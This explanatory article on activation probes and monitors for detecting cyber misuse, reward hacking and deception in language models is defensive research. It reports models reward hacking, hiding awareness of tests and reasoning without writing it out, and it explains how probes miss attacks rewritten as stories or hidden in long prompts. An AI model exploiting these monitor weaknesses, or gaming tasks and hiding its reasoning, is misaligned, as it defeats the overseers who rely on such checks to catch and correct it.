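However, refusal is a disposition, and the hub-and-spoke prediction is about concepts. Moral judgement in Qwen2.5 7B held up fairly well after its moral direction was removed, which suggests that value concepts may be more redundant than the conduct that depends on them. A fair test would remove the same number of weights from one model, either all from a single block or evenly from every block. It would then measure, in each case, whether the model can still explain a harm, recognise it in a new case and refuse to cause it.

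## Monitoring value-related activity

To detect a problem, a monitor needs only one place in the network where the signal is readable, whereas an editor removing a disposition has to deal with every part that can produce it. Suppose layers 10, 20 and 30 each carry enough information to identify a request as harmful. A probe at layer 20 works well, but deleting the information there achieves little because the other two layers still supply it.

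A monitor's designers also don't need to know which weights produce the signal, or whether later layers use it. According to the January 2026 paper highlights in the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*, Google DeepMind's probe reads a single middle layer, while Anthropic's reads every layer. The hub-and-spoke theory's suggestion to look in the middle is therefore convenient for monitoring but not necessary, since a developer with enough compute can read every layer. However, the monitor will miss any misbehavior that doesn't produce the signal.

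### Training a probe and setting its threshold

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers ran the model on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless, recorded the activations at a middle layer, and adjusted each probe's weights until attacks scored high and harmless prompts low. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

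A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts the most weight because almost all real traffic is harmless.

Finally, they tested the probes on prompts that differed in kind from those used to set the threshold. For example, the ordinary prompts were about anything except coding when they set the threshold, and only about coding in the test. The table compares the probe they selected with a plain linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the prompts as text:

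| | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

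The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages all the token scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A 100-token request in a 200-token prompt gives an average of 4.5, well above the threshold. The same request in a prompt of 1,000,000 tokens gives (1,000 − 999,900) ÷ 1,000,000, or about −1, so the probe misses it.

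The selected probe uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the score. But a high score is also more likely to occur by chance in a long prompt. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but falsely flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The researchers trained these probes only on short prompts, so the long prompts tested how well the probes work on inputs that differ from their training data. A better design solved that problem but not the problem of attackers who adapt, since the selected probe missed over 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

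A newer probe monitors the model's replies as well as the user's requests. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built it for Reflection AI's model Beam in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). The probe has about 350,000 weights and updates a running summary at every token. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages. A monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra chip slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

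The probe had some advantages in this comparison. It had trained on over a million passages labelled by the same procedure as the test passages. That procedure also left a passage unlabelled when a language model's answers to questions about the rules led to conflicting verdicts, so the hardest cases did not count towards the score.

### When misconduct is rare

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of those and falsely flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is true.

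A second check can improve this a great deal. Suppose that a language model reviews each alarm, confirms 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After an independent second check | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| After a second check with similar weaknesses | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

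The second check takes little compute because the language model reads only about 1% of the exchanges, but it misses nine or ten of the harmful ones. Most of the benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both mistake exchanges such as a student's security homework for harmful ones, the language model may wrongly confirm 20% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, as shown in the last row.

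Developers combine checks in this way. Kramár and colleagues passed the roughly 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the agents the company uses internally. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

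Another option is to rank the alarms so that people can start with the worst. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has run since June 2026. Instead of using a probe, the monitor prompts Claude after each reply to assess the conversation and give it a priority for human review. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, as in the example above, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, which also makes mistakes. The method also relies on the model to report honestly, so it is better suited to detecting misuse by users than deception by the model.

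Rarity is much less of a problem for some kinds of misconduct, such as reward hacking. This means earning a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended, for example by finding the hidden tests. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs in tests of three open-weight models on three benchmarks. If half of 1,000,000 runs involve reward hacking, the probe in the example raises 475,000 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are true.

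### Topic or intention?

A probe for deception may detect that a text is about deception, not that the model is deceiving anyone. Similarly, a person's concept cell for Jennifer Aniston responds to her written name even when she isn't present. If a language model uses the same direction to represent its own deception and other people's, the probe may raise a false alarm when the model summarises a crime novel.

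Goodfire's results suggest that models share directions in this way. Its researchers computed a reward-hacking direction from simple code examples, then looked for ordinary internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image for its own later use. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the direction represents a real concept rather than an accident of the code examples. This is good evidence, but it also means that reading about cheating can activate the direction. Goodfire reports that its probes nonetheless caught cases of reward hacking that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

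Topic also affects the Gemini probe. It falsely flagged harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked, about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, even though the researchers had trained it on such questions. But it flagged 91% of short attacks and only 7% of these questions, so it can't be detecting the subject alone. A probe for a value similarly needs training examples of neighbouring values. Many models barely separate loyalty from authority, so a probe trained without such examples could easily confuse the two.

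Alfano and colleagues went further by labelling each passage of a conversation separately. If a user asks for help stealing passwords and the model refuses, the request is labelled harmful and the refusal harmless, although both are about stealing passwords. Training on such pairs teaches the probe to distinguish harmful passages from harmless ones on the same topic.

Deception is harder, because researchers usually have to tell the model to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes, including two by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). One of the two was trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on simple role-play scenarios. Either probe could learn to detect the instruction or the role instead of the lie.

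*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" are the same label. If half the instructions are deceptive, and the model would have a reason to lie in every trial, then:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under honest instructions) + lying rate under deceptive instructions]

If a model lies in 10% of trials under honest instructions and 60% under deceptive ones, with equal numbers of trials for each, its behavior matches the instruction in ½ × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75 of trials. A probe that detected only the instruction would therefore be right about lying 75% of the time. If the model always followed its instructions, that probe would be right every time, and researchers could not tell from any score on these trials whether a probe detects lying or the instruction. They have to compare lies with truthful answers given under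 the same instruction. When the study tested such probes on a model's own answers in a game, the probes did not rank actual lying consistently.

Probes for truth have a similar ambiguity. If the model answers every training example truthfully, a probe may learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. In the game, probes trained on truthful answers still detected the correct answer in the middle layers when the model lied, and gave the opposite reading only in later layers. This fits the idea that middle layers represent the model's knowledge and later layers prepare its response, so a monitor for lies may need to read both.

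*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that its probes detect intent rather than patterns of content. Each training pair contains the same sentence, such as one about the blue whale, after a prompt to pretend to be honest and after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive, so the probes can't learn to distinguish the two from the sentence itself. The study then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses to more complicated scenarios. However, the prompts in each pair still differ, so the probes may instead detect that the model is playing a deceptive character.

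### Finding genuine examples

To determine whether a probe detects intent, researchers need examples in which they know a model was trying to deceive someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that there aren't yet enough such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and describe three things that can look like it.

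Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes.

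The second is fiction. In one honesty test, the model is told that it guards classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The test counts this response as dishonest, although the model may have treated the prompt as a request for a story.

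The third is a change of belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always stopped playing the characters in the honesty test when told that it could. If the prompt changed what Gemini "believed" about itself, its claim to be Qwen was an error rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem:

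- Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- They could use cases in which the model writes out its plan to deceive. The labels are then fairly clear, but a probe trained on them may detect only plans that the model writes down.
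- They could train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it. They would then have to check that the training had produced the belief and not just a habit of speech.
- They could study agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. This gives better evidence of belief, though the deception may still be a reflex.

A probe trained on simple lies might also detect strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept this, but point out that nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic lies. A company would need that confirmation before halting a model's deployment because of a probe's score.

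The shortage of labels is less serious for cyberattacks and reward hacking, because people can largely judge from the record what the user asked for or what the agent did. The best evidence for probes therefore comes from cases where a probe least needs to identify the model's own motives. According to the newsletter's comparison, the Google DeepMind and Anthropic probes both target misuse, and neither deals with a model that learns to evade its probe during training.

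### Translating activations into text

One way to avoid labels is to have a model describe its activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both copies are rewarded more for closer reconstructions, so the descriptions tend to become more informative without anyone labelling examples of deception.

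Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods. Finding these cases with a probe would have required someone to think of the possibility in advance.

However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. *AI safety at the frontier* notes in its paper highlights of May and June that the tool invents specific details, and that themes that recur across descriptions are more trustworthy. The results also depend on the layer, and writing hundreds of tokens about a single activation takes far more compute than running a probe.

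Developers have a growing reason to accept that drawback. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to find. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise expects, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
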